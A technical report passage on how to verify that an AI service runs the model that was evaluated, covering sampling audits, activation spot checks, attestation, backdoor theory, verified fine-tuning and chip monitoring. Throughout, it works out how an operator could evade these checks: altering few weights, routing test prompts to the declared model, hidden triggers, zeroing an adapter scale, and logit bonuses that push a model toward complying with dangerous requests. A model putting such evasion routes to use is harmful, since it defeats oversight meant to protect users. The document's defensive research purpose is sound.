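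A verifier also has to trust the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic and its partners used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, and they wrote a second verifier in Lean to compare with the fast one. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. FlashProve is still a research prototype, but Razzaq says its intended uses include letting regulators enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models.

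### Committing to every answer and proving a few

A provider can save most of this cost by proving only a random sample of answers, provided that it can't predict which ones. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, designed a protocol that works this way with ordinary serving software:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision version of its model.
2. While answering each request, the server records how its model scored the possible tokens at every choice. It sends the user a commitment to this record along with the answer.
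3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's. Once the answer and the commitment have arrived, the auditor reveals who it is and asks for a proof.
4. The server runs the full-precision model on the same request, forcing it to pick the same tokens, and proves how far the recorded scores are from the recalculated ones.
5. The auditor flags the answer if too many tokens show a large distance.

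The server has to force the same tokens because a tiny rounding difference can change one word, after which the two answers may have nothing in common. The distance between the two models' probabilities for the next token, $P$ and $Q$, is

$$d(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t |P(t) - Q(t)|,$$

where the sum runs over all possible tokens $t$. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no token in common. When Guo and colleagues served Llama 3 70B at its normal 16-bit precision, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens. Rounding the model to 8 bits raised this to 1.7%, and substituting the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 raised it to 11%.

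The auditor could flag between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller substitute, and between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from a model rounded to 8 bits. Guo and colleagues estimate that it would wrongly flag fewer than one in 100,000 answers from the declared model. They extrapolated this rate because none of the few thousand such answers they tested was flagged. Keeping the records slowed the server by at most 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, but the auditor asks for very few.

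These proofs came from an enclave on an ordinary processor, so the prototype still depends on secure hardware. A provider could replace the enclave with a zero-knowledge proof, but would then need the conversion to whole numbers that IMMACULATE was designed to avoid.

Guo and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned copy, and their analysis deliberately excludes an attacker that would serve one. They assume that the provider cheats to save money, does so on at least 10% of requests, and won't use extra computing to serve a different model. Under these assumptions, they prove that the provider gains nothing by falsifying its records, because producing scores closer to the declared model's would take more computing than it is willing to use. A fine-tuned copy takes as much computing to run as the original, so an operator that serves one isn't doing it to save money. That operator also has the original,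 so it could run both models, send users the altered model's answers, and record the original's scores wherever they are compatible with the words it sent.

An honest record from a fine-tuned model might still be detectable, because changed weights shift the scores in a consistent direction, whereas rounding errors scatter them. The shift would probably be large on requests the fine-tuning was meant to affect and small on most others, so an auditor who sends only ordinary questions could miss it.

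### How many altered answers get through

Suppose a server sends a share $\alpha$ of requests to an altered model, the verifier checks a random share $s$ of all requests, and a check on an altered answer succeeds with probability $d$. The chance of at least one detection in $n$ requests is

$$P = 1 - (1 - \alpha s d)^n.$$

Take a server that uses the altered model for one request in 10,000, and a verifier that checks 1% of requests and never misses an altered answer. Each request then has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the server. For detection to be 90% likely, the number of requests has to reach

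$$n = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 2{,}300{,}000.$$

About 230 of those requests will have received an altered answer. A server that alters one answer in ten reaches the same chance of detection after only 2,300 requests, but by then it will also have sent about 230 altered answers. That number is roughly $2.3/(sd)$ and depends almost entirely on the checking.

This explains why sampling works so well against substitution for profit. A provider saves perhaps a fraction of a cent on each answer, so the savings from 230 answers don't justify risking a scandal. But an attacker who wants a model to explain one dangerous procedure, or to insert one flaw into a customer's code, may need only one altered answer.

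Checks that often miss make this much worse. If each check catches 1% of altered answers, as in Guo and colleagues' example, the server can send about 23,000 altered answers. False alarms also become a problem. If one answer in 10,000 is altered, a checked request has a one-in-a-million chance of raising a true alarm and up to a one-in-100,000 chance of raising a false one.

The verifier could check a larger share of requests, but each proof costs 41 to 94 times as much as the inference itself. Proving 1% of answers would therefore add roughly 41–94% to a provider's computing bill.

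The formula also assumes that the altered answers are spread randomly over the requests the verifier might check. If the server reserves the altered model for particular customers, an auditor who sends its own requests will never receive an altered answer. Those customers would have to demand the proofs themselves. IMMACULATE already sends every user a commitment, so a provider could give them all the right to an audit.

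### Spot checks inside the calculation

Anchuri and colleagues do without the proof and let the verifier inspect a small part of the model's calculation directly. A neural network computes a long series of numbers called activations, each from the activations in the layer before:

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big),$$

where $w_{ij}$ are weights and $\phi$ is a fixed function. The server commits to all the activations behind an answer with a Merkle tree. The verifier then sends a random number, which selects one activation in the output layer and a path from there back to the input, with one activation in each layer. The server reveals the activations on the path, all those that feed into them and the committed weights that connect them. The verifier recalculates each activation on the path and compares it with the revealed one.

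On a desktop computer, committing to the calculations of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same machine to prove the model's answer. The server sends about 3.4 megabytes, and the verifier needs 12 milliseconds to check them. These requirements are low enough that a provider could offer spot checks on every answer, although each check reveals some of the weights.

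Anchuri and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model by comparing Llama 2's chat version with its base model on 25 short texts. The weights differed by about 5% on average. The mismatch between the revealed and recalculated activations rose from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last, and checks along random paths consistently detected it. They also tried to forge records for the chat model by adjusting the activations step by step. None of about 3.5 million paths through the forgeries came close to passing.

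But turning a base model into a chat model takes far more training than removing the chat model's refusals. The theory behind the scheme covers only substitutes whose outputs differ substantially from the declared model's, because such models should also differ internally in many places. A real service would need some tolerance for rounding differences between machines, and the changes from a light fine-tune might fall within that tolerance.

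An attacker could also confine the fine-tuning to a few places. The verifier recalculates each activation from the inputs the server reveals, so an activation whose own weights haven't changed will pass even if its inputs come from an altered part of the model. If an attacker alters the weights behind 40 of the 4,096 activations in one layer, a random path goes through one of the 40 about 1% of the time. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for a server that may forge its records freely: checking one path can't guarantee a detection rate above $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of activations in the widest layer. Checking more paths makes detection more likely but requires larger messages.

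### Repeating the calculation with a trusted copy

A verifier that holds the weights can run the model again. An evaluator or a regulator with a secure computing centre might hold them, and anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model. Replaying an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the verifier already has the complete text and can process all the tokens at once instead of producing them one at a time.

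The difficulty is again numerical noise. TOPLOC, a 2025 method, has the server send compact hashes of certain features of its activations. Unlike ordinary hashes, these stay similar when the inputs are similar. The verifier recalculates the features and accepts the answer if they are close enough to the server's.

Another approach uses the model's reply as evidence. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues originally proposed it to stop intruders from smuggling a company's model weights out through a server's replies. The verifier needs to know the random seed behind each choice of token. For example, the declared model might begin its reply to a dangerous request with "I" (as in "I can't help") 97% of the time and with "Sure" 3% of the time. The seed gives a number between 0 and 1, and the model says "I" if the number is below 0.97. If the number is 0.40 and the reply begins with "Sure", something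 is wrong. Without the seed, the verifier couldn't distinguish this reply from the 3% of cases in which the declared model does say "Sure". Noise affects the check only when the number is very close to 0.97.

This could be a sensitive test for fine-tuning. If the altered model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's by a distance $d$, the two models will choose different tokens from the same seed at least a fraction $d$ of the time. An average distance of 0.01 would therefore produce, on average, at least ten mismatched tokens in a 1,000-token reply. The verifier can compare this with the handful that noise produces in replies from the original model. A fine-tune that barely changes the probabilities on a given request would still pass, but it would also have had almost no effect on that reply.

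The seed must come from someone other than the server, or be fixed before the server sees the request. Otherwise a dishonest operator could search for a seed that makes the altered model's first few words look legitimate.

### Tests on answers alone

If the server keeps no records and provides no seeds, the verifier can only send prompts and study the replies. Anthropic considers it unreliable to judge a model from its output alone. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats the problem as a statistical test. The auditor starts by assuming that the deployed model behaves exactly like a reference copy that the auditor can run, and rejects that assumption if the replies differ by more than chance would explain, whether the cause is rounding, fine-tuning, hidden instructions or a different model.

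Honest services also differ from one another because they use different hardware and software. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to tolerate these differences. Its false-alarm rate stayed within the target on 26 honest services, and within a few hundred requests it detected a provider that sent 10% of requests to a different model. The requests cost a few cents, and scoring the replies with a local copy of the model took a few minutes on a GPU. If the provider altered only one request in 10,000, an auditor sending 300 requests would have a 3% chance of receiving even one altered reply.

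How easily such tests detect a fine-tuned copy depends on which questions the auditor asks. In the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo described earlier, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. An auditor who sent ten harmful requests could expect the altered model to answer three or more in almost every test, and the original to do so in fewer than one test in 1,000. An attack that takes very little training can therefore be easier to detect than rounding to 8 bits, which hardly affects which requests a model answers.

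But a dishonest provider could recognise harmful requests as a likely test and send them to the declared model. The rank-based method uses prompts that resemble ordinary traffic to prevent this. If the provider sent every harmful request to the declared model, its other users would get refusals again too. It could avoid that by giving the altered model only to selected accounts.

For changes that are harder to guess, the auditor can use prompts for which the model gives two tokens nearly equal probability. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the first token by about 1.105. If the original model chose that token 50% of the time, the altered model chooses it about 52.5% of the time. If the original chose it 99% of the time, the share rises only to 99.09%. Detecting the change with 90% probability and a 5% risk of a false alarm takes about 3,400 requests in the first case and about 95,000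 in the second. If the service reveals its token probabilities, the auditor can read the shift from a few replies, as long as it is larger than the noise.

An auditor without a reference copy can record a service's replies to a fixed set of prompts during the safety evaluation, then send the same prompts every week, if the provider's terms of use allow it, and compare the replies. RESF, one of several such methods that Mei and colleagues cite, fingerprints a model to detect tampering. These tests can show that a service has changed since its evaluation, even if its name hasn't. They can't show that the evaluated model was the declared one, and a change in the replies may come from new serving software instead of new weights.

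A careful attacker can also train the altered model to keep its old answers on everything except the target. If two models give the same probabilities on every prompt the auditor tries, no statistical method can tell them apart, however many replies it collects. A trigger that the auditor doesn't know about has this effect. A user who receives the triggered reply could still expose the change by demanding a proof that it came from the committed weights, which would not have produced that text.

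## What can change while the weights still match, and how are approved updates handled?

A server can load exactly the weights that evaluators tested and still give very different answers. The weights only determine how likely each next token is for a given input. Other software supplies part of that input, selects the tokens and controls whether the user sees the result, and a hash of the weights covers none of this.

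Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes companies make after release into three layers. The model layer covers changes to the weights, through further training or rounding to lower precision. The system layer covers changes to what surrounds the weights: hidden instructions, filters, retrieved documents, tools, the tokenizer, limits on computation per answer, and the rules that route a request to one model or another. The surface layer covers differences between products, as when a company's chatbot and its interface for programmers run different versions under one name. A weight hash can reveal changes in the model layer but misses most of the others.

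Such differences are common. Seven companies in the survey offered both a chatbot and a programmers' interface, and none disclosed which dated version its chatbot was running. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own interface doesn't have.

### Changing the answers without changing the main file

An adapter can do almost everything that fine-tuning the main weights can do. It changes a weight matrix $W$ into

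$$W' = W + \lambda BA,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the adapter's two small matrices and $\lambda$ is a scale that the server reads from its settings. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, tested this scale on models with 4 and 8 billion weights. With $\lambda = 2$ the adapter changed the answers, and with $\lambda = 0$ the model produced exactly the same tokens as it did without an adapter. Hashing the adapter file is therefore not enough. If a developer keeps some of its safety training in an adapter, an operator could switch that training off by editing one number.

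An operator can also change how the server chooses tokens. If the model gives token $t$ the probability $P(t)$, the server can add a bonus $b(t)$ to the token's score, so that the new probability is

$$P'(t) \propto P(t)\,e^{b(t)}.$$

Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" 3% of the time. A logit bonus of 5 for that word raises this to 82%, and a reply that begins that way is more likely to comply.

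*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that suitable bonuses can turn a model's probabilities into any others that use only tokens the model might have chosen anyway. An operator could use this to match the probabilities of a fine-tuned model, but would need to know them at every step. The simplest way is to run the fine-tuned model alongside the approved one. The server could then give the fine-tuned model's answers while still holding the approved weights. Camargo presents no evidence that a large provider secretly does this.

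Steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations. In the emergent misalignment research described earlier, this made a model misbehave without any fine-tuning. Retrieval can restore knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data. An operator can also route selected requests to a second model or turn off the filter that checks the answers.

Reports from secure hardware cover some of these changes, because they include the hash of the serving program. If that program has no code for steering activations, a server running it can't steer them. But programs usually read hidden instructions, filter settings and routing rules from separate files, which the hash doesn't cover.

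### What a fuller statement would contain

Camargo proposes attesting these inference policies together with the weights. The hardware would sign

$$R = \mathrm{Sign}_K\big(H(W),\ H(\text{policy}),\ H(\text{sampler}),\ H(\text{code}),\ t\big),$$

where the policy covers steering, token bonuses and filters, the sampler chooses the tokens, and $t$ is the time. For a company that offers a customer-service assistant with one adapter and a document search, the full statement might look like this:

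| Part of the service | What the statement records | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Main weights | Hash | A fine-tuned main file |
| Adapter | Hash, and a scale of 2 | A different adapter, or one switched off |
| Tokenizer | Hash | Text that reaches the model in an altered form |
| Hidden instructions | Commitment to the text | New instructions |
| Steering and token bonuses | "None" | A push towards certain answers |
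| Sampling | Hash of the settings | More random or more predictable answers |
| Document search | Hash of the collection | Added or removed documents |
| Filter | Hash of its code, weights and threshold | A weaker filter, or none |
| Routing | "No other model" | Requests answered elsewhere |
| Serving program | Hash | Code that ignores the settings above |

The rows for the adapter, tokenizer and routing are additions to Camargo's list. The company can keep its instructions secret by publishing only a commitment to them and showing the text to an auditor. Signing such a statement for every answer needn't be slow. Duddu and He have the enclave create a signing key. The hardware attests this key once, and the enclave then uses it to sign the statement for each answer.

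Some parts don't have a fixed hash. A live web search returns different pages every day, so the statement could record either the search program alone or the text it retrieved for each answer. If the instructions include the date or the user's name, the company can commit to a template. Evaluators have to test the model together with its prompt, adapter and filter, because a safety report on the bare model doesn't show how it behaves with them.

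Attesting that a filter ran is easier than relying on it to work. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent and an open-source filter in an Amazon enclave and had the hardware sign each response. Their check caught every simulated attack, including a change to one line of the filter's code. Responses took about a third longer, and the server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one.

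However, the filter missed 46% of the unsafe content in the researchers' test. Its code is public, so a dishonest developer can practise getting past it. The filter's own model ran on an outside service, so the signature shows that the program called this service but not which weights the service used. The researchers warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

### When the harm is part of the declared run

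A model can pass every check in the table and still be dangerous, because the developer may have built the harm into the declared run. Proof of origin shows only which procedure produced the weights, and tests may not be able to show whether the resulting model is safe.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. In one method, the altered model behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid digital signature made with the attacker's private key, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ. Replaying the declared training could expose this backdoor, because honest training wouldn't produce the part that checks signatures.

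An attacker could use a subtler method to plant a backdoor that replaying the training run would not reveal. The attacker runs the declared algorithm on the declared data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so repeating the run with the same numbers reproduces the backdoor exactly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained classifier, even with access to the weights and those random numbers. A verifier could block this particular method by supplying the random numbers.

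*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models. These results prove that such backdoors can exist, but not that anyone has put one in a commercial model. Much cruder backdoors can also get past tests, including one with a three-word trigger that Qi and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5 Turbo. If a developer had included the training examples for that backdoor in its declared data, every attestation of the model would have been valid.

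Evidence of origin still helps after someone discovers the harm. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious employee who adds a backdoor to the training set and deletes the examples once training ends. If the company has committed to its data, deleting the examples would change the hash. An investigator who learns the trigger can then search the committed data for it.

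### Harmless changes that break the hash

A model's hash can also change without any wrongdoing. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name "deepseek-chat" had referred to ten successive releases over 19 months. Companies that host open-weight models often round the weights to save memory, which changes the hash. Of the seven hosts surveyed, only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it served each model.

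Even an update to the surrounding software can stop a service. In Li and colleagues' system, the adapter's owner sends the decryption key only after checking the server's start-up record. An automatic update changed three entries in that record, and the owner's verifier withheld the key. The refusal was correct, since a hash doesn't show whether a change is harmless, but a commercial service would have gone down until someone approved the new record.

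A developer has three main ways to handle an update:

| Approach | Evidence for the new version | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate and attest every version | Its own hash and test results | Behaviour that the tests miss |
| Attest the original and a declared change | A signed record linking the old hash to the new one | Whether the change made the model worse |
| Verify the fine-tuning job | Evidence that the declared data and settings produced the new weights | Whether the data was harmful |

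Evaluating every version gives the best evidence about its behaviour, but a full evaluation may take longer than the time between releases. Chan and colleagues expected developers to keep training their models on users' feedback, and suggested repeating the verification for that data each time.

Declaring a change works best for rounding, which is a fixed calculation. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the signed record their enclave produces for a rounded model could also cover fine-tuning. This record doesn't show that the changed model behaves like the original. In their tests, the rounded model scored 0.47 on summarising and the original 0.58, while their shares of toxic answers were almost the same, at 2.4% and 2.6%. The test set-up also gave the original room for longer inputs, which may explain part of the difference.

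The hosting company Replicate offers a simpler aid. It labels each model version with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can note the hash and request the same version later. Users still have to trust Replicate to run the version they request.

### How AFTune checks a fine-tuning job

AFTune, the system that Jin, Zhang and colleagues built, lets a customer check that a provider fine-tuned a secret model as agreed. The customer supplies the data and settings but never sees the weights. The training runs on ordinary GPUs, and a secure enclave repeats small parts of it afterwards:

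1. Before agreeing to any job, the provider publishes the hash of its original model, so it can't prepare a special version for one customer. The customer hashes the training data.
2. The provider divides the job into blocks. Each block covers a few neighbouring layers of the model for a few training steps, for example four layers for eight steps.
3. During training, the provider saves what passes between blocks: the activations, the correction signals that travel back through the layers, and the weights at the start and end of each group of steps. It sends the customer the hashes of these records.
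4. After training, the customer chooses which blocks to check. The provider can't know the choice while it is training.
5. An enclave loads a chosen block and compares its saved records with the hashes. It then repeats the calculation and checks that the results match within a small tolerance.

Each block's output is the next block's input, so the checks form a chain back to the original model and the customer's data. The enclave never has to hold the whole model.

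The measurements below are for jobs with 2,048 training examples:

| Job | Training time without and with AFTune | Stored records | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 63 and 76 seconds | 146 GB | 48 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adapter | 45 and 53 seconds | 115 GB | 34 seconds |
| Qwen3 14B, all weights | 115 and 135 seconds | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
| Qwen3 14B, adapter | 80 and 90 seconds | 151 GB | 41 seconds |

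Training takes 13–21% longer, which many customers could accept. Storage is a bigger problem, because at the same rate, fine-tuning all the weights of the Llama model on 100,000 examples would produce about 7 terabytes of records. Training only an adapter saves little space, because most of the records are activations and correction signals.

The Llama model has 32 layers and the job took 128 steps, which makes 128 blocks. Checking them all would take one enclave more than an hour and a half, although several enclaves can share the work. A customer who checks 5% of the blocks has a 99.3% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the training. But if the provider alters the weights in only one block, the chance of catching the change is no higher than the share of blocks checked.

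Substituted training data is easier to find because data enters only through the lowest layers. The customer can check all 16 of those blocks in about 13 minutes, which would expose ten harmful examples inserted into a single step.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a malicious change to the weights could be small enough to fall within the tolerance. The smallest changes they found that would plant a backdoor or force a wrong answer on one example were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences between machines. This is encouraging for any method that replays short stretches of training, but they did not try to remove a model's refusals, so it is unclear whether that takes a larger change than the tolerance allows.

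AFTune can also check the finished model's answers by recording and repeating parts of the calculation in the same way. At 16-bit precision, the rounding differences were about as large as some malicious changes to the activations, so Jin, Zhang and colleagues recommend at least 32 bits for checking answers. A provider that normally serves its model at 16 bits would need more memory and computing power to follow this advice. The scheme also depends on the enclave, and fails if someone steals the enclave's signing key.

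### Proving adapter training

A zero-knowledge proof could replace both the enclave and the random sampling. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves each part of adapter training was done correctly: the model's prediction, the calculation of the corrections, and the update to the adapter. The system keeps the weights and the data secret, and has run on Llama models with up to 13 billion weights.

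The system checks matrix multiplications with sumcheck, the protocol behind many proofs of single answers. Other operations don't reduce to additions and multiplications, so the prover shows that each of their results appears in a public table of correct values. If the secret values are $s_i$, the table entries are $t_j$, and $m_j$ counts how often each entry occurs, then

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\beta + s_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\beta + t_j}$$

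must hold for a random number $\beta$ that the verifier picks. Suppose the table contains the numbers 1 to 5 and the secret values are 2, 2 and 5. The equation holds when the counts for 2 and 5 are 2 and 1. If the prover slips in a 7, nothing on the right can match $1/(\beta + 7)$, and the equation fails for almost every $\beta$.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues say that such proofs take so much computation that the method is restricted to adapters. Adapter training updates few weights, but the calculation still passes through the whole model. The newest systems for proving a model's answers take 41 to 94 times as long as the original computation. If proofs of training reached the same ratio, the 45-second adapter job in the table would take about 30 to 70 minutes to prove. Checking every AFTune block of that job in one enclave would take about 73 minutes, so proofs may become competitive for customers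 who want every step checked.

### Services with many customer versions

Customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's service, according to Jin, Zhang and colleagues. A provider of such a service can attest the original model once and issue a short record for each customer's version. The record would contain the hashes of the adapter and training data, the adapter's scale, the training settings and the account that ordered the job. Hashing a 100-megabyte adapter would take about a fifth of a second at the speed the *PAL\*M* prototype hashed model files, so a server could hash each adapter when loading it.

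Attestation is harder when one machine serves many versions of a model. Commercial systems save money by keeping one copy of the main model on a GPU and applying different customers' adapters to requests in the same batch. Li and colleagues allow only one adapter per enclave, which makes it clear which version answered. If customers shared an enclave, each would need separate keys and conversation memory. The signed record for each answer would also have to identify the adapter, or a customer could receive another customer's version while the main model's hash still matched.

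Verified fine-tuning on harmful data still produces a harmful model. AFTune assumes that the customer is honest and the provider may cheat, but in many fine-tuning attacks the customer is the attacker. If a customer uploads ten examples that teach the model to comply with dangerous requests, every block will pass because the provider carried out the training as requested.

The provider therefore has to screen the data and test the result, and an enclave could attest that it did both. A basic test can be cheap. At the GPU price that Schnabl and colleagues reported for an 8-billion-weight model, testing 300,000 customer versions on 100,000 tokens each would cost $36,000 in total. Testing larger models would cost more, and the tests could still miss a hidden trigger.

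### When an update needs a new evaluation

A developer that frequently updates its model needs a way to decide which versions require a full evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall suggest looking at what changed. The developer can also measure how much the model's behaviour changed.

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, presents a test for this, called DISCERN. The developer runs the old and new versions on the same requests. Wherever they give the same answer, they are equally right or wrong, so any difference in their error rates must come from the requests on which they disagree. If $\Delta$ is the increase in the error rate and $\rho$ the share of requests with different answers, then

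$$|\Delta| \le \rho.$$

If the old and new versions disagree on fewer than 1% of requests, the new one can't be more than one percentage point less accurate, so nobody has to work out which answers were correct. Otherwise, people check a sample of the disagreements. The method remains valid even if the developer looks at the results continuously and stops as soon as they are clear.

With a tolerance of one point, DISCERN approved 56% of harmless updates without human checking. For harmless updates with more disagreement, people had to check a median of 327 answers, compared with 2,906 when they checked requests at random. DISCERN caught 98.6% of the updates that were at least two points worse and raised no false alarms on 2,406 harmless ones. The experiments included fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but only on classification tasks. The guarantees don't cover open-ended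 chat, where two good answers can differ in every word.

This kind of test works much better for rounding and routine maintenance than for a possible attack. If an altered model misbehaves on one request in 10,000 and otherwise gives the same answers, the two versions disagree on only 0.01% of requests, so DISCERN would approve the update without anyone reading an answer. A developer could reduce this risk by separately comparing the versions on dangerous requests and recording only whether each one refuses. That would quickly expose an ordinary attack on refusals if the program that classifies the answers is accurate, but it would still miss a secret trigger. New training data or a weaker filter should therefore lead to a new safety evaluation even if the two versions seem to behave alike.

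Small losses can also add up. If each of 20 updates is almost one point worse than the version before it, every update can pass while the latest model is nearly 20 points worse than the one evaluators tested. The developer can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one that had a full evaluation.

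## Could chip monitoring show that no undeclared fine-tuning took place?

Chip monitoring probably could not show this, because fine-tuning needs so little computing. Attestation shows what one server is running, but its operator could copy the model to other chips in the same data centre, fine-tune the copy and leave the attested server untouched. To rule this out, a verifier would have to know what every chip had done. Most proposals for monitoring chips are meant for training runs that occupy thousands of chips for months, whereas a fine-tune can finish on one chip in a few hours. Monitoring has a better chance of catching the altered model later, while it answers requests.

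### How many chips to inspect

In Shavit's scheme, where chips record hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments, inspectors visit a random sample of chips. They check each chip's serial number against a registry of owners, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. To catch a forbidden run with probability $p$, they have to inspect at least

$$s = \frac{T_m}{T}\cdot\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

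chips in each monitoring period, where $q$ is the chance that a single inspection finds evidence:

$$q = (1 - e^{-fT_m})\cdot\frac{H}{aTC}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of operations in the run, $a$ is the number of operations one chip can perform per day, $T$ is the length of the run in days, $C$ is the number of chips the developer owns, $f$ is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and $T_m$ is the length of the monitoring period in days.

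The fraction $H/(aTC)$ is the share of the developer's chips that the run occupies. The term $1-e^{-fT_m}$ is the chance that a chip working on the run throughout a monitoring period records at least one snapshot.

Shavit worked out examples for chips that perform $10^{15}$ operations a second and take 0.1 snapshots a day, with a 30-day monitoring period and a 90% chance of detection:

| Training run | Operations | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips |
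|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 243 | 24,300 |
| Chinchilla-280B (hypothetical) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 |

Larger runs are easier to detect because they use more chips. Assuming chips three times as fast and 10 million of them worldwide, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect a run of $10^{25}$ operations anywhere. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

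The fine-tune of a 70-billion-weight model described earlier takes $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations. At the same chip speed, that is 4,200 seconds, or 70 minutes on one chip. The chance that the chip records even one snapshot in that time is

$$1 - e^{-0.1 \times 70/1440} \approx 0.5\%.$$

Chips rarely reach their top speed. At a third of that speed, the job would take three and a half hours and the chance of a snapshot would rise to 1.4%. Inspectors would still have to examine the right chip, so if they examined one in ten, the overall chance of detection would be between 0.05% and 0.14%. Splitting the job among several chips would not change the chance of a snapshot, because the total chip time stays the same.

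A 90% chance of a snapshot during a 70-minute job would require about 47 snapshots a day, or one every half hour. Each snapshot briefly freezes the chip, and other chips working on the same job may have to wait. If a snapshot copied all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory, the chip would produce almost 4 terabytes of copies a day. Shavit also describes chips that send each hash to a server the verifier trusts and wait for a reply before resuming work. Inspectors then wouldn't need to visit every chip to read its hashes, but they would still need to visit some to look for tampering.

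Some chips would also have to be exempt from monitoring. Scientists use the same hardware for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell which chips were training neural networks. A secret fine-tune could run on an exempt chip.

### Snapshots of a model in use

Shavit suggests in a footnote that chips could also take snapshots during inference, when a model is answering requests. A verifier that missed the fine-tuning could then still find the altered weights in use. If the model runs on $n$ chips for $t$ days, the chance of at least one snapshot is

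$$P = 1 - e^{-fnt}.$$

At two bytes per weight, a 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day:

| Activity | Chance of a snapshot |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one chip for 70 minutes | 0.5% |
| Serving on two chips for one hour | 0.8% |
| Serving on two chips for one day | 18% |
| Serving on eight chips for one day | 55% |
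| Serving on two chips for 12 days | 91% |
| Serving on eight chips for 30 days | Almost 100% |

An operator who offers an altered model to customers for weeks would therefore probably leave a trace, but one who needs only a few answers could finish within an hour. These figures also assume that the verifier receives every hash. If inspectors instead examine a tenth of the chips, the chance in the 12-day example falls from 91% to about 13%.

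Snapshots taken during inference should be easier to check than those taken during training, because the weights stay the same while the model answers requests. The verifier could compare the snapshots with the committed weights without replaying any training. However, different programs keep weights in different parts of memory, and the chip must be able to identify which parts to copy. If it copied only the main weights, it would miss an adapter stored elsewhere.

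### Accounting for every operation

Compute accounting is meant to rule out undeclared fine-tuning by adding up everything the chips did. If a developer can show that its declared jobs used 99% of its computing capacity, at most 1% was left for undeclared work.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee proposals of 2025 would enclose a processor with each chip to monitor all the data going in and out. Petrie and colleagues describe it issuing a signed receipt for each piece of work, recording the data used and the number of operations. It could also confirm that a chip had been idle. Processors could combine these receipts across many chips, so the verifier would see only a total and a statement that no job broke the rules. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers the engineering.

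A complete set of receipts would include one for every fine-tune, however small, so this design could in principle prove that no undeclared fine-tuning took place on the monitored chips. But as of April 2026, Ansari had found no working prototype of tamper-resistant metering built into chips. The survey cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would then take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters were meant for debugging, and an operator who controls the firmware might be able to falsify the counts.

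For existing chips, the verifier would have to estimate the total from outside. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three ways to do this:

1. Count the hours during which chips were active, then work out how many hours the declared jobs would have needed if the developer ran them efficiently.
2. Measure how much power the chips used and estimate the number of operations from that.
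3. Check that each chip's pattern of power use or data traffic fits a declared job.

The first method depends on how fully the jobs used the chips, which Baker and colleagues report can range from below 1% to about 90%. A declared run of $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, on chips with a top speed of $10^{15}$ operations a second, would need 5 million chip-hours at 35% of that speed and 4.86 million at 36%. An error of one percentage point would therefore hide about 140,000 chip-hours, enough for 40,000 of the example fine-tunes. Speed can also vary during an honest run. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

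The second method has a similar problem, because training programs often repeat a calculation instead of fetching the earlier result from memory. Suppose a developer declares $10^{25}$ operations while its chips perform $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. The difference could be legitimate repetition, but it would also be enough for more than a million of the example fine-tunes.

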